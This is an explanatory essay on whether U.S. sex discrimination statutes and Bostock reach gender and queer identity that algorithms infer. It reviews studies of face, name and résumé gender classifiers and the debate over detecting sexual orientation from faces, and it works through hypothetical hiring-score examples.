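# Whether U.S. Sex Discrimination Law Covers Gender and Queer Identity Inferred by Algorithms

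## What does sex discrimination law forbid, and how does gender enter an automated decision?

United States sex discrimination law consists of several federal statutes, each covering one area of life such as work, credit or housing, and a clause of the Constitution that restrains government. A job applicant rejected by careless or arbitrary software has a claim under discrimination law only if the rejection can be tied to a characteristic that Congress or the courts have singled out, such as race, religion or sex. Lawyers call the people who share such a characteristic a protected class. *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, Swisher's 2026 essay in the Stanford Law Review, describes the protected class as the central organizing principle of this body of law. Automated decisions fit that principle awkwardly because a machine-learning model sorts people by statistical patterns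 in its training data, and those patterns need not match any category in the statutes.

Automated decisions are now common. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, by Banks, Charles and colleagues, describes algorithms that screen job applications before any person reads them, and similar systems in mortgage lending and college admissions. The statutes regulate employers, creditors and landlords whatever tools they use, so software does not exempt them, though it makes existing legal questions harder to answer.

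### Five statutes

Congress has never passed a single sex discrimination act. The main federal statutes are these:

- Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employment. Its text in the U.S. Code forbids an employer to refuse to hire, to fire or otherwise to discriminate against a person "because of such individual's" sex, and it binds employment agencies, unions and training programs too.
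- The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. Under the text on the Justice Department's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page, no creditor may discriminate on the basis of sex or marital status in any aspect of a credit transaction, and anyone who regularly arranges credit counts as a creditor.
- The Fair Housing Act covers the sale and rental of homes. Its text in the U.S. Code bars refusing to sell or rent a dwelling, or otherwise making it unavailable, because of sex.
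- Title IX, in the U.S. Code's *Discrimination Based on Sex or Blindness* chapter, covers education programs that receive federal money.
- Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act covers health programs that receive federal money or that the federal government runs. As the text on FindLaw shows, its sex provision is a cross-reference to the ground that Title IX prohibits.

Because of that cross-reference, a ruling on the word "sex" in a school case can change a hospital's legal duties to its patients. None of the five statutes mentions gender identity or sexual orientation in its core prohibition, so any protection for transgender or gay people has to come from the word "sex".

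### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and equal protection

Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Sometimes the proof is direct, as when a company reserves a job for men, but usually a court has to infer the motive. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists four facts that allow the inference under Title VII: the plaintiff had a protected trait, suffered an adverse employment action, was otherwise qualified, and lost out to someone without the trait. An applicant rejected by software will often struggle to prove the last fact, since rejected applicants rarely learn who else applied.

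Title VII's text helps such plaintiffs in one respect, because they need only show that sex was "a motivating factor" in an employment practice, even if other factors also played a part. An employer whose scoring formula uses sex therefore could not defend it by pointing to the two hundred other inputs. The employer also cannot use business necessity as a defense against a claim of intentional discrimination. The main exception is narrow and allows an employer to consider sex where it is a genuine occupational qualification, reasonably necessary to the normal operation of that particular business.

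A disparate impact claim does not require proof of motive. The Supreme Court first accepted one in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), against a power company whose diploma and test requirements screened out Black applicants without measuring how well they would do the job. Congress added the theory to Title VII in 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) illustrates the steps with an employer that requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall. Applicants point out that the rule excludes far more women than men. The employer must then justify the rule, perhaps by showing that workers have to reach high shelves. The applicants can still win if they prove that a less discriminatory alternative, such as providing step stools, would meet the same need.

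Under the four-fifths rule in federal employment regulations, a group's selection rate is suspect if it falls below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a test passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the test fails the rule. A plaintiff cannot win a case with that figure alone. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the plaintiff must also identify the practice that causes the gap between the groups' rates, and a Title VII plaintiff who wins on disparate impact cannot collect the damages available for intentional discrimination.

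Disparate impact is also less widely available. The Supreme Court confirmed it for housing in 2015, and courts and agencies have applied it to credit, but private plaintiffs under Title IX have to show intent. Even in employment law, where it is most secure, disparate impact is now in dispute. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, interprets the law's disparate impact provisions unconstitutionally.

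The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment binds governments. A private company's hiring software is outside it; a state agency's is inside. Courts test a government classification with a strictness that depends on who is being sorted, and the Congressional Research Service's *West Virginia v. B.P.J* (2026) sets out three levels:

| Level of review | Typical classification | What the government must show |
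|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | Income, disability | A reasonable relation to a legitimate purpose |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Sex | A substantial relation to an important objective, with an "exceedingly persuasive justification" |
| Strict scrutiny | Race, national origin | Narrow tailoring to a compelling interest |

Lawyers call any standard stricter than rational basis heightened scrutiny. Federal appeals courts disagree about which level of scrutiny applies when a government singles out transgender people. The Supreme Court majority declined to decide the question in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), which upheld two state laws limiting girls' and women's school teams to "biological females". The majority reasoned that the two laws sorted athletes by sex. Its example of a transgender classification was a mixed team that barred all transgender students.

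Constitutional claims also require intent. Under a 1979 precedent that Swisher discusses, officials must have chosen the policy at least partly because it would harm a group. Foreseeing the harm is not enough, so a state agency that buys a screening tool knowing that it rejects more women would probably not have the required intent.

### What the words mean

The National Academies' *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022) provides definitions that an expert panel agreed on at the request of the National Institutes of Health. It defines sex as a set of bodily traits, including chromosomes, hormones, gonads and external genitalia. Medical staff usually assign sex at birth, as male or female, by looking only at the genitalia. An estimated 1.7% of people have an intersex trait, meaning that their traits do not all correspond to one sex.

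Gender is the broader social concept. It includes gender identity, which the panel calls a core element of who a person is; gender expression, such as clothing and hair; and cultural expectations of men and women. A transgender person has a gender identity that differs from the sex recorded at birth. "Non-binary" is an umbrella term for gender identities outside man and woman. The panel's definition of "transgender" includes non-binary people, though not all of them use the word for themselves. Sexual orientation covers attraction, behavior and how a person identifies, and these can differ. For example, a woman may be attracted to men and identify as lesbian. "Queer" is an umbrella term for minority sexual orientations and gender identities, and some people also use it for a non-binary gender.

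These definitions do not bind courts or agencies, and federal officials have adopted a very different one. In Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (2025), President Trump defined sex as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female" and excluded gender identity from the term. The order governs how the executive branch interprets federal law. Agency forms that require a person's sex must now offer those two options and may not request gender identity.

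Courts have moved in a similar direction on some statutes. In *B.P.J.* the Supreme Court held that "sex" in Title IX can plausibly mean only biological sex, "particularly in the sports context". A federal court in Mississippi had already struck out the parts of a 2024 health care rule that extended Section 1557 to gender identity, and the health department will not enforce them (Federal Register, 2026).

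Sex discrimination law can protect transgender people even if "sex" is defined biologically. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court assumed that "sex" meant biological sex and still held that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII. According to the Congressional Research Service, Justice Gorsuch, who wrote *Bostock*, made the same point in his concurrence in *B.P.J.* People disagree about what "sex" means, and even those who accept the biological definition can disagree about when treating someone worse for being transgender or gay counts as treating them worse because of sex.

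### One hiring tool, three kinds of gender data

In a hypothetical case, a private hospital chain buys software to rank applicants for a billing job. Applicants fill in an online form, upload an identity document and a résumé, and record a short video. The software scores each applicant, and recruiters see only the top fifth. Gender can enter the score as recorded sex, as a label the software infers, or as a pattern in data that has no gender column.

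**Recorded sex.** The form has a box for sex with two options, and the software copies the sex marker from the identity document. The National Academies panel found that most data collection instruments combine sex and gender in a single question, which may specify sex, gender or neither. Two transgender women might reasonably interpret the question differently and tick different boxes, and a non-binary applicant may have no accurate option.

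If the vendor has built the formula so that "female" lowers the score, this is close to the plainest form of disparate treatment, because people chose that input. Under the U.S. Code, an employer may not "limit, segregate, or classify" applicants because of sex in a way that tends to deprive them of opportunities, so merely storing the data does not violate that provision if it never affects anyone's chances. The parallel provision for employment agencies bars classifying a person for employment on the basis of sex, without that qualifier. A software vendor that a court regarded as an employment agency would therefore be subject to stricter wording than its customers are.

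The case is harder when the software compares the two records. A transgender woman ticks "female" on her application, but her license still reads "M", so the software treats the mismatch as a sign of fraud and rejects the application. Although nobody wrote a rule about transgender people, the mismatch exists only because of how the two documents record her sex. Whether she was therefore rejected "because of" sex depends on how far a court extends the reasoning of *Bostock*.

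**Inferred gender.** Suppose the hospital deletes the box and stops reading the marker, but the vendor still runs automated gender recognition on the video. This software labels a person's gender from an image, a voice or a name, usually as male or female. The label goes into the applicant's file and is used in the score. The applicant never supplied it and may never learn of it. The label may also be wrong, and if the only options are male and female, it will always be wrong for a non-binary person.

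The legal difficulty arises when software infers the wrong sex. Title VII protects a person from decisions made because of "such individual's" sex. Suppose the software labels a man as female and lowers his score for it. A narrow reader would stress the word "such" and object that the employer acted on a sex he does not have. A broad reader would reply that the employer penalized an applicant for being female, which Congress prohibited, and that a wrong guess should not be a defense. The narrow reading has the odd result of giving employers more protection when their software is less accurate.

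Now the hospital also drops the gender recognition and keeps only a ranking model that the vendor trained on the résumés of past employees who did well. Swisher lists word choice, gaps in employment, commuting distance, and educational background as typical inputs for such tools. None of these is gender, but if women in the applicant pool have more career breaks than men, a penalty for gaps will fall harder on women. A transgender applicant whose earlier employers know only a former name could wrongly appear to have a gap.

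When software makes a decision, it is hard to say that anyone acted because of sex. Banks and colleagues consider the intent standard "unworkable, if not incoherent" for AI systems, because complex models are hard to explain in a way that would let a court infer a human motive. Swisher agrees that software has no intent but grants that the people who build or deploy it might. The lawsuit against Workday, a maker of hiring software, shows the practical effect. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, sometimes at two in the morning. A federal court in California dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in 2024, but the disparate impact claims were still pending when Swisher wrote.

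Unless a court accepts one of the inputs as a proxy, or stand-in, for sex, the applicant can only claim disparate impact. Banks and colleagues call it the principal framework capable of reaching such disparities. Swisher is less hopeful, because when a hundred inputs interact, there may be no single practice for the plaintiff to blame. Title VII partly addresses this problem by letting a plaintiff challenge a whole decision process as one practice when its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". That provision looks well suited to a model with inseparable inputs, but the plaintiff has to persuade the court that they are inseparable.

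Both essays draw their evidence mainly from race, and it may not apply to gender or queer identity. In Banks and colleagues' lending example, where people shop and live predicts default partly because residential segregation and inherited wealth have tied those facts to race. Women live in the same households and neighborhoods as men, and queer people mostly grow up in families that are not queer. Career gaps, names and word choice may still reveal a person's gender or queer identity. How reliably they do so is an empirical question, and the answer for women may not hold for transgender or gay applicants.

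Title VII also limits how an employer can correct such a pattern. It forbids adjusting the results of employment-related tests, or using different cutoff scores, on the basis of sex. If a court counted the ranking as such a test, the hospital could not add five points to every woman's score, but it could stop penalizing career gaps for everyone.

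## How do systems infer gender and sexual orientation, and whom do they get wrong?

Software infers gender by comparing a person's data with data from people whose gender someone has already labeled. The data may be a photograph, a first name, a résumé or a list of Facebook pages the person liked. The software can return only the labels its developers included, and it tends to work best on people who resemble those in its training data.

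### From a photograph to a label

Automated gender recognition from faces usually works like this:

1. Developers collect a large set of photographs, and people label each face male or female.
2. A program finds the face in each photograph and converts it into a long list of numbers.
3. Training adjusts a formula until it turns those numbers into the human-supplied label as often as possible.
4. When a customer submits a new photograph, the formula produces a score for each label, and the customer gets back the label with the higher score.

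Nobody asks the person in the new photograph anything.

Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, examined ten commercial image-analysis services. Eight returned a gender, and all eight used two categories. Where a service reported its confidence, the score for the chosen label never fell below 0.5, as one would expect if the two labels' scores must add up to 1. Clarifai, one of the services, scored a picture of a young woman next to a statue as 0.500002 female and 0.49997 male. A customer who stored only the chosen label would not know that the scores were nearly equal.

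A developer no longer has to build a gender classifier. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) used Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, a freely downloadable model that accepts images and text, to label every face in images from nearly 40,000 search terms as male or female. The model labeled 67.3% of the 1.2 million faces male. The researchers wanted to measure patterns in internet images, but an employer could use the same model to infer an applicant's gender from a video. Because the model responds in ordinary language, it could also respond that it cannot tell, so limiting it to two labels is now more a design choice than a technical limit.

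### The arithmetic of two labels

More training data cannot make a two-label classifier right about a non-binary person's gender identity, yet the failure barely shows in a test on the general population. Let *n* be the non-binary share of the people in the test and *a* the software's accuracy on everyone else. Then:

overall accuracy = (1 − *n*) × *a* + *n* × 0

Suppose 100 of 10,000 job applicants are non-binary, and the software mislabels all of them but is right about 99% of the other 9,900. It labels 9,801 people correctly, so the vendor can truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. Non-binary people are 1% of the applicants but account for 100 of the 199 errors. If the vendor's test set contains no non-binary people, the advertised figure rises to 99% and the results don't show those errors.

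Errors can also fall mostly on one group when a correct label exists. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They sorted the portraits by perceived gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and ran them through gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%. The error rate for lighter-skinned men never exceeded 0.8%, while the rate for darker-skinned women ranged from 20.8% for Microsoft to 34.7% for IBM. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the portraits but accounted for at least 61% of each classifier's errors.

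To check whether poorer photographs from some of the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru analyzed the South African members separately. Those portraits had consistent lighting and pose and included a wide range of skin types. The gap remained, and every one of Microsoft's errors in that group involved a darker-skinned woman. The audit could not measure errors about transgender or non-binary people because its labels recorded only whether a person looked like a man or a woman.

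Scheuerman and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft on 2,450 clear, public Instagram photographs of single faces. They collected 350 photographs for each of seven hashtags that people had used to label their own gender.

| Hashtag | Correct, average of four services | Lowest and highest service |
|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1% to 100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4% to 99.4% |
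| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4% to 94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7% to 76.0% |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0% | 0%, by calculation |

The services were right about half the time on average across the seven equally sized groups. With the same accuracy for each group, they would be right about 97% of the time in a hypothetical crowd of 10,000 people that included 50 trans women, 50 trans men and 100 non-binary people, with the rest split evenly between other women and men.

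The figures describe products as they were in 2019, and people who announce their gender in a hashtag may not look like people who don't. Scheuerman and colleagues also note that photos tagged #man and #woman may include transgender people. They suspect that the vendors' training data contained few transgender faces, though they could only infer this from the results. They think the low score for trans men may mean that the services had learned a narrower range of appearances for "male" than for "female".

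The services also disagreed about individuals. Three of them labeled an agender person (someone who has no gender) male, while Amazon's labeled the same person female. The person's T-shirt read "not cis", meaning transgender or at least not conventionally gendered. An applicant's inferred gender may therefore depend on which vendor the employer uses.

### Names and online behavior

Guessing gender from a first name requires little more than a table of names and genders. The job site Jobindex lists gender as "Not provided" for everyone who registered a résumé after September 2021. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes how researchers checking recruiting on the site for gender bias inferred the missing genders. They took about 600,000 first names with self-reported genders, counted how often each name went with each gender, and gave every remaining job seeker the more common label for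 their name, or no label if the name wasn't in the table.

The method makes predictable errors. If 700 of every 1,000 people named Robin in the table are men, the software labels every Robin male and gets the other 300 wrong. It will mislabel a transgender woman whose account still carries her former name, and it will label a non-binary person male or female, whichever is more common for their name. Pronouns can correct some of these errors. According to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, LinkedIn infers gender from first names and pronouns together.

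Software can infer a trait from many weak clues in online behavior. It starts with users who have disclosed the trait, finds the pages they like more often than other users do, and then scores people who have not disclosed it. Michal Kosinski of Stanford warned in 2013 that algorithms could accurately reveal intimate traits from Facebook Likes, which were then public by default. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics of their later work on faces, reports that Facebook hid Likes from public view within a few weeks.

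Systems also do not always use the gender that a user reports. Facebook added more gender options to its profiles, but research that Scheuerman and colleagues cite found that the company still sorted non-binary users into two categories for advertisers.

### What a résumé gives away

A résumé can reveal gender even without the name. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, worked with 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight U.S. technology firms. They matched 174,000 men's résumés with 174,000 women's that were similar in experience, degree and skills, because men and women often apply for different jobs, which would have made gender too easy to predict. Each classifier's score is roughly the chance that it can tell a man's résumé from a woman's when given one of each, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

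A simple model that weighs individual words scored 0.85 at predicting gender from full résumés. Its score fell to 0.75 after Parasurama and Sedoc removed names, email addresses, hobbies, and words such as "waitress", but a more advanced language model scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. "Forklift" and "sergeant" were associated with men, and "ballet" and "collaboratively" with women. Parasurama and Sedoc had to remove the 40,000 most predictive features to bring the language model close to chance. Well before that point, the résumés had lost information that a screening model needed to predict callbacks.

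In their word lists, "lgbt" ranked second among the words that most strongly suggested a man. An applicant who mentions an LGBT student group on a résumé gives the screening model a word it can use, whatever the employer's policy says.

Gender can affect a system's decisions even if nobody asks for it. Suppose a company trains a model to predict which applicants will get a callback, and its recruiters used to favor men. Words that men use more often will then correlate with callbacks, and training will give those words extra weight. Something similar happened with Amazon's experimental résumé tool, in a case that became public in 2018. According to Parasurama and Sedoc, the tool did not take candidate gender as an input, but it rated men's résumés higher after training on past hiring data. Men were more likely to use words such as "executed" and "captured".

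Language models can also add gender cues when they write a résumé from a profile that had none. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with 40 invented names, half male and half female. They had several language models write a German résumé for every combination, then deleted the names and neutralized gendered job titles. A simple classifier still correctly identified whether the original name was male or female for 82.5% of GPT-4o-mini's résumés and 87.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

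Since the qualifications were identical, the difference came from the models, much of it from their choice between near-synonyms. For women, the models tended to write *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a skilled worker. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to write *Fachmann*, which the researchers had already converted to a neutral form. An applicant who asks a chatbot to polish a résumé may therefore add a gender signal that an employer's anonymizing software will not catch.

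Leininger and colleagues say that a recoverable gender signal is a precondition for biased hiring, not evidence of it. The effect may be weaker in English, which has fewer gendered nouns. Neither résumé study tested whether software can recognize a transgender or non-binary applicant, because both used only two gender labels.

### Sexual orientation and faces

Wang and Kosinski (2018), in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, started a long debate about what can be inferred from a face. They ran 35,326 photographs from a U.S. dating site, where users say whether they are looking for men or women, through existing face-recognition software and trained a classifier on the output. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the classifier picked the gay man 81% of the time, and it was right 71% of the time for women. With five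 photographs per person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges did little better than chance. Everyone in the sample was white, and the study left out bisexual people.

The classifier evidently detected something, but what it detected is disputed. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, rebuilt two of the models, and Kosinski and Wang count that work and a 2022 paper as successful replications. They reported that, on average, gay men had narrower jaws and lesbians had larger jaws than straight people of the same sex, and noted that this fits a theory about hormone exposure before birth.

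In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argue that grooming and camera angles are a simpler explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans about their appearance and found that straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, eyeshadow alone was enough to tell which was which 63% of the time. Adding six more yes-or-no questions, on topics such as hair length, lipstick and outdoor work, raised the figure to 70%, almost exactly what the face classifier achieved from one photograph. They also argue that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which makes the chin look bigger.

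Their explanation seems better, at least for women, because it accounts for the same accuracy without assuming hidden biological differences. Whether the software relied on the shape of her jaw or her lack of eye makeup may not matter to a lesbian it has flagged, but it affects who else gets flagged. Software that responds to styling will miss gay people who dress conventionally and flag straight people who don't. It may also do worse on a driver's license photo than on one chosen for a dating profile.

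The pairwise test also makes the classifier sound more useful than it would be in practice, since half the people in it are gay. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) considered a population in which 4% are gay and a detector correctly classifies 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 360 of the 400 who are gay and 960 of the 9,600 who are straight, so only 27% of those flagged would be gay. This share falls as the group gets smaller. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, only about 8% of the people flagged by an equally accurate detector would be members.

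Kosinski and Wang reply that nobody has to flag so many people. In their example, 70 of 1,000 men are gay. The 100 men with the highest scores include 47 of the gay men, and the top ten include nine. Both calculations are right, but they describe different dangers. An employer who rejected everyone above a moderate score would reject mostly straight applicants, while someone who wanted a short list of gay men to harass would get a fairly accurate one.

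### What current models do with queer identities

Commercial chatbots now tend to refuse when users openly ask them to guess someone's sexual orientation. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) showed image models from Google and OpenAI 150 computer-generated faces and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused. When asked which of two people was more likely to be gay, they refused more than 90% of the time.

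The models refused far less often when asked to edit a picture. Datta and colleagues asked them to make 1,002 faces look gay or straight, in combination with a racial identity, and told them not to use flags or symbols. Google's model refused about one request in a thousand, and OpenAI's refused between 17% and 30%, depending on the set of images. The team then trained separate classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones, which were right 83% to 88% of the time. Two batches of "gay" pictures, or two of "straight" ones, were almost impossible to tell apart.

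The original faces were not of real people, so they had no sexual orientation. Whatever the classifiers detected must have come from the models' associations about how gay people look. An employer who used a similar model to describe applicants on video might bring those associations into hiring without asking about orientation, though the experiment did not test that.

*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) points to related problems in text models. It measured the probabilities that models assigned to gender words after a sentence that mentioned a sex characteristic. Larger models linked male traits to "man" and female traits to "woman" more strongly than smaller ones did, and several models gave unusually low probabilities to "genderqueer" and "genderfluid". A model with such associations might treat a transgender applicant's records as inconsistent, but that is a guess about how it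 would behave in use.

Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked language models and people survey questions about social perceptions. Both gave more negative stereotypes for sexual and gender minorities, and the models also wrote stereotyped characters when asked for stories. Neither text study measured a hiring or lending decision. The models in all three studies are older than the best ones on sale in late 2026, and newer ones may behave differently.

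### Can software observe gender at all?

Some critics would object to automated gender recognition even if its error rates fell. In 2018 the researcher Os Keyes reviewed the academic literature on the technique. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, Keyes argued that it inherently excludes transgender people because it relies on physical features to determine gender. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) likewise treats gender as a matter of self-identification.

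If gender depends on how people identify, two people with very similar faces can have different genders, and a person can come out as non-binary without any change to their face. Even the best software therefore cannot determine someone's gender from a photograph. It can only guess from how people who look similar usually identify. The guess will be right for most people, as the 98% figures suggest, and wrong mainly for those whose identity differs from what others expect. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) notes a further objection, that transgender and gender non-conforming people feel harmed when a system assigns them a gender they did not ask for.

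One reply to the critics is that the software only needs to estimate how a person would look to an onlooker, which a photograph can show. Clarifai called its feature "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine", and Buolamwini and Gebru labeled their parliamentarians by how others perceived them. On this account, the critics are right about identity, but the software can still do harm when its label is wrong. A recruiter who dislikes hiring women will turn away anyone who looks like a woman to him, and software that gives lower scores to people labeled "female" can do the same to a trans man.

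Vendors have not always said whether "male" and "female" refer to gender identity or biological sex. Buolamwini and Gebru found no documentation explaining this from the three companies they tested. The choice of definition can reverse which answers count as errors. Scheuerman and colleagues counted "male" as the right answer for trans men, and the services gave it 70.5% of the time. Under the definition of sex in Executive Order 14168, the right answer would be "female", so the same services would be wrong about the same men 70.5% of the time. Non-binary people would also have a correct label under the order, though it would not describe their gender identity.

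## Does "because of sex" cover a machine's decision about a gay or transgender person?

In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for gay and transgender employees, using a test of causation. To apply that test to software, a programmer can easily change one value in an applicant's file and see whether the score changes, but it is harder to decide which other values should change with it.

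### Why the employees won

*Bostock* combined three lawsuits. Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate who had worked there for a decade, shortly after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company fired Donald Zarda, an instructor, days after he mentioned that he was gay. A Michigan funeral home fired Aimee Stephens, who had presented as a man when she was hired, after she wrote that she would return from vacation living as a woman. For the purposes of the appeal, the employers did not dispute that they had fired the three for being gay or transgender. The only legal question left was whether firing someone for that reason is firing them "because of" sex. In a software case, the parties would usually dispute the reason too.

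Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, accepted the biological definition of "sex" for the sake of argument and relied on the words around it. "Because of" calls for the but-for test, which means changing one thing at a time to see if the outcome changes. An event can have several but-for causes, as when a collision happens both because one driver ran a red light and because the other failed to signal. An employer therefore cannot escape liability by naming a second cause. "Discriminate against" means treating someone worse than others in a similar position, and in a disparate treatment case the employer must do so intentionally. The word "individual" means that courts must consider how the employer treated each person, not how it treated men and women as groups. An employer who fires Hannah for being unfeminine and Bob for being unmasculine breaks the law in both cases, even though it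 treats the sexes about equally.

Gorsuch then imagined two employees who are both attracted to men and who differ, in the employer's mind, only in that one is a man and the other a woman. An employer that fires the man for that attraction penalizes him for something it accepts in the woman. His second example was an employer that fires a person identified as male at birth who now identifies as female, but keeps an otherwise identical employee identified as female at birth. In both examples, changing the fired employee's sex changes the outcome. Gorsuch agreed that being gay or transgender is a different concept from sex, but he argued that an employer cannot penalize someone for being gay or transgender without also relying on that person's sex.

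### Mothers, pensions and batteries

The majority leaned on older cases in which an employer had used sex openly but could point to something else as its real concern.

In 1966 Martin Marietta told Ida Phillips that it was not accepting job applications from women with preschool-age children, although it employed men with children that young. Women were 70% to 75% of the applicants for the job she wanted and 75% to 80% of the people hired, so the company had no apparent bias against women in general. The Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Phillips v. Martin Marietta Corp.* (1971), reproduced on FindLaw, that Title VII does not permit "one hiring policy for women and another for men." But it sent the case back so that the company could try to prove that young children interfered more with women's work than with men's, which might have satisfied the exception for genuine occupational qualifications.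 Justice Marshall objected to allowing even that defense.

A hiring model could apply the same rule by deducting points for having young children only when the applicant is female. It might still select women at a higher rate than men, but *Phillips* suggests that this would be no defense.

*Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978) comes closer to a case about a predictive model. The department paid equal monthly pensions to men and women of the same age, seniority and salary. Because women live longer on average, it deducted 14.84% more from their wages than from those of comparable men. Everyone accepted the generalization, but the U.S. Supreme Court still found discrimination because many women die younger than the average man and would never recover the extra money.

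The *Manhart* Court also noted that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the difference in life expectancy. The department had used sex to predict lifespan, which depends partly on habits it hadn't measured. Title VII has no defense for sex-based charges that reflect real differences in cost, so a vendor who argued that adding sex made its hiring scores more accurate would be making an argument the Court rejected in 1978. The Court did refuse to order refunds of past contributions because pension administrators might reasonably have thought such plans were lawful, but an employer that scores applicants by sex today could hardly claim the same.

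An employer's good intentions do not make an explicit sex rule lawful either, as Justice Blackmun explained in *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls, Inc.* (1991). The company made batteries and barred women from jobs with lead exposure unless they had medical proof that they could not bear children. It wanted to protect future children, but it let fertile men choose whether to take the risk, despite evidence that lead also harms male reproduction. The lower courts had treated the policy as neutral and accepted a defense of business necessity. The Supreme Court held that a policy's explicit terms determine whether it discriminates, whatever the employer's motive, and that an explicit sex rule can survive only if sex is a genuine occupational qualification.

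A developer may add sex to a model to predict staff turnover without any hostility toward women. Under *Johnson Controls*, that lack of hostility would not excuse an employer whose formula lowers a woman's score because of her sex. The vendor might reply that managers wrote the rule in that case, whereas an automated training process set the model's weight on sex. That reply seems weak if the developers chose to include sex and the employer knew it, but it is much stronger if nobody supplied sex and the model found a proxy for it.

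### Which value to flip

Suppose a scoring model receives an applicant's recorded sex and the recorded sex of the applicant's partner. It gives every qualified applicant 70 points and subtracts 20 if the two sexes match:

score = 70 − 20 × *m*

Here *m* is 1 if the partners have the same recorded sex and 0 if they don't. An applicant needs 60 points for an interview. Daniel, who has a husband, scores 50.

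| Change to Daniel's file | Resulting applicant | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Man with a husband | 50 | Rejected |
| Applicant's sex only | Woman with a husband | 70 | Interview |
| Partner's sex only | Man with a wife | 70 | Interview |
| Both | Woman with a wife | 50 | Rejected |

Under the *Bostock* majority's approach, a court would compare Daniel with the woman who has a husband. She gets an interview, so his sex is a but-for cause of his rejection. His partner's sex is another but-for cause, because the man with a wife also gets an interview, but a second cause does not excuse the employer. The employers in *Bostock* argued for a different comparison, which here would be with the woman who has a wife. They argued that changing only a gay man's sex also changes his orientation from gay to straight, so a fair test of sex has to hold orientation constant. Daniel loses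 on that comparison, because she is rejected too. The model and its scores are the same either way, so the outcome depends entirely on which comparison the court uses.

Gorsuch defended his choice with the example of an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. If he rejects a woman who applies to be a mechanic, that is obviously sex discrimination, because he would have hired a man. But the employer could say that this comparison changes both her sex and her failure to conform to 1950s gender roles. Holding nonconformity constant would mean comparing her with a man who applied to be a secretary, and the employer would have rejected him too. Nobody thinks the employer should win that argument, so anyone who wants to hold orientation constant in Daniel's case has to explain why nonconformity should not be held constant in hers.

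Justice Alito, dissenting, accused the majority of rigging its comparison. He wrote that a gay man and a straight woman are not identical apart from sex to an employer who objects to gay employees. He set out the same four combinations of sex and attraction and pointed out that the two rejected people differ in both their sex and the sex they are attracted to. They share an attraction to their own sex, which he took to be the employer's real objection.

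Justice Kavanaugh's dissent, which concentrated on sexual orientation, was willing to assume that the majority's reading was literally correct, but argued that courts should follow a phrase's ordinary meaning. A ban on vehicles in a park literally covers a baby stroller, but no good judge would apply it to one. He also imagined an employer who must dismiss two of four employees: a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man and a lesbian. An employer hostile to women would fire the two women, while one hostile to gay people would fire the lesbian and the gay man. Kavanaugh thought ordinary speakers treat these as different kinds of discrimination, and he noted that Congress lists sexual orientation separately from sex when it wants to cover both. On his view, showing that Daniel's score rises when his sex changes would not settle the case.

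Kavanaugh's objection is somewhat persuasive as a description of how people talk. Gorsuch conceded that the plaintiffs would probably have told friends they were fired for being gay or transgender. But Phillips would probably have said she was rejected for having young children, and she still had a sex discrimination claim.

### What an audit can miss

An auditor who tests software for sex discrimination has to make the same choice, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the developer replaces the partner's sex with a column that records each applicant as gay or straight. The new formula subtracts 20 points from anyone marked gay, which leaves every score unchanged. The auditor changes Daniel's sex to female but keeps the "gay" label. His score stays at 50, and the auditor reports that sex has no effect.

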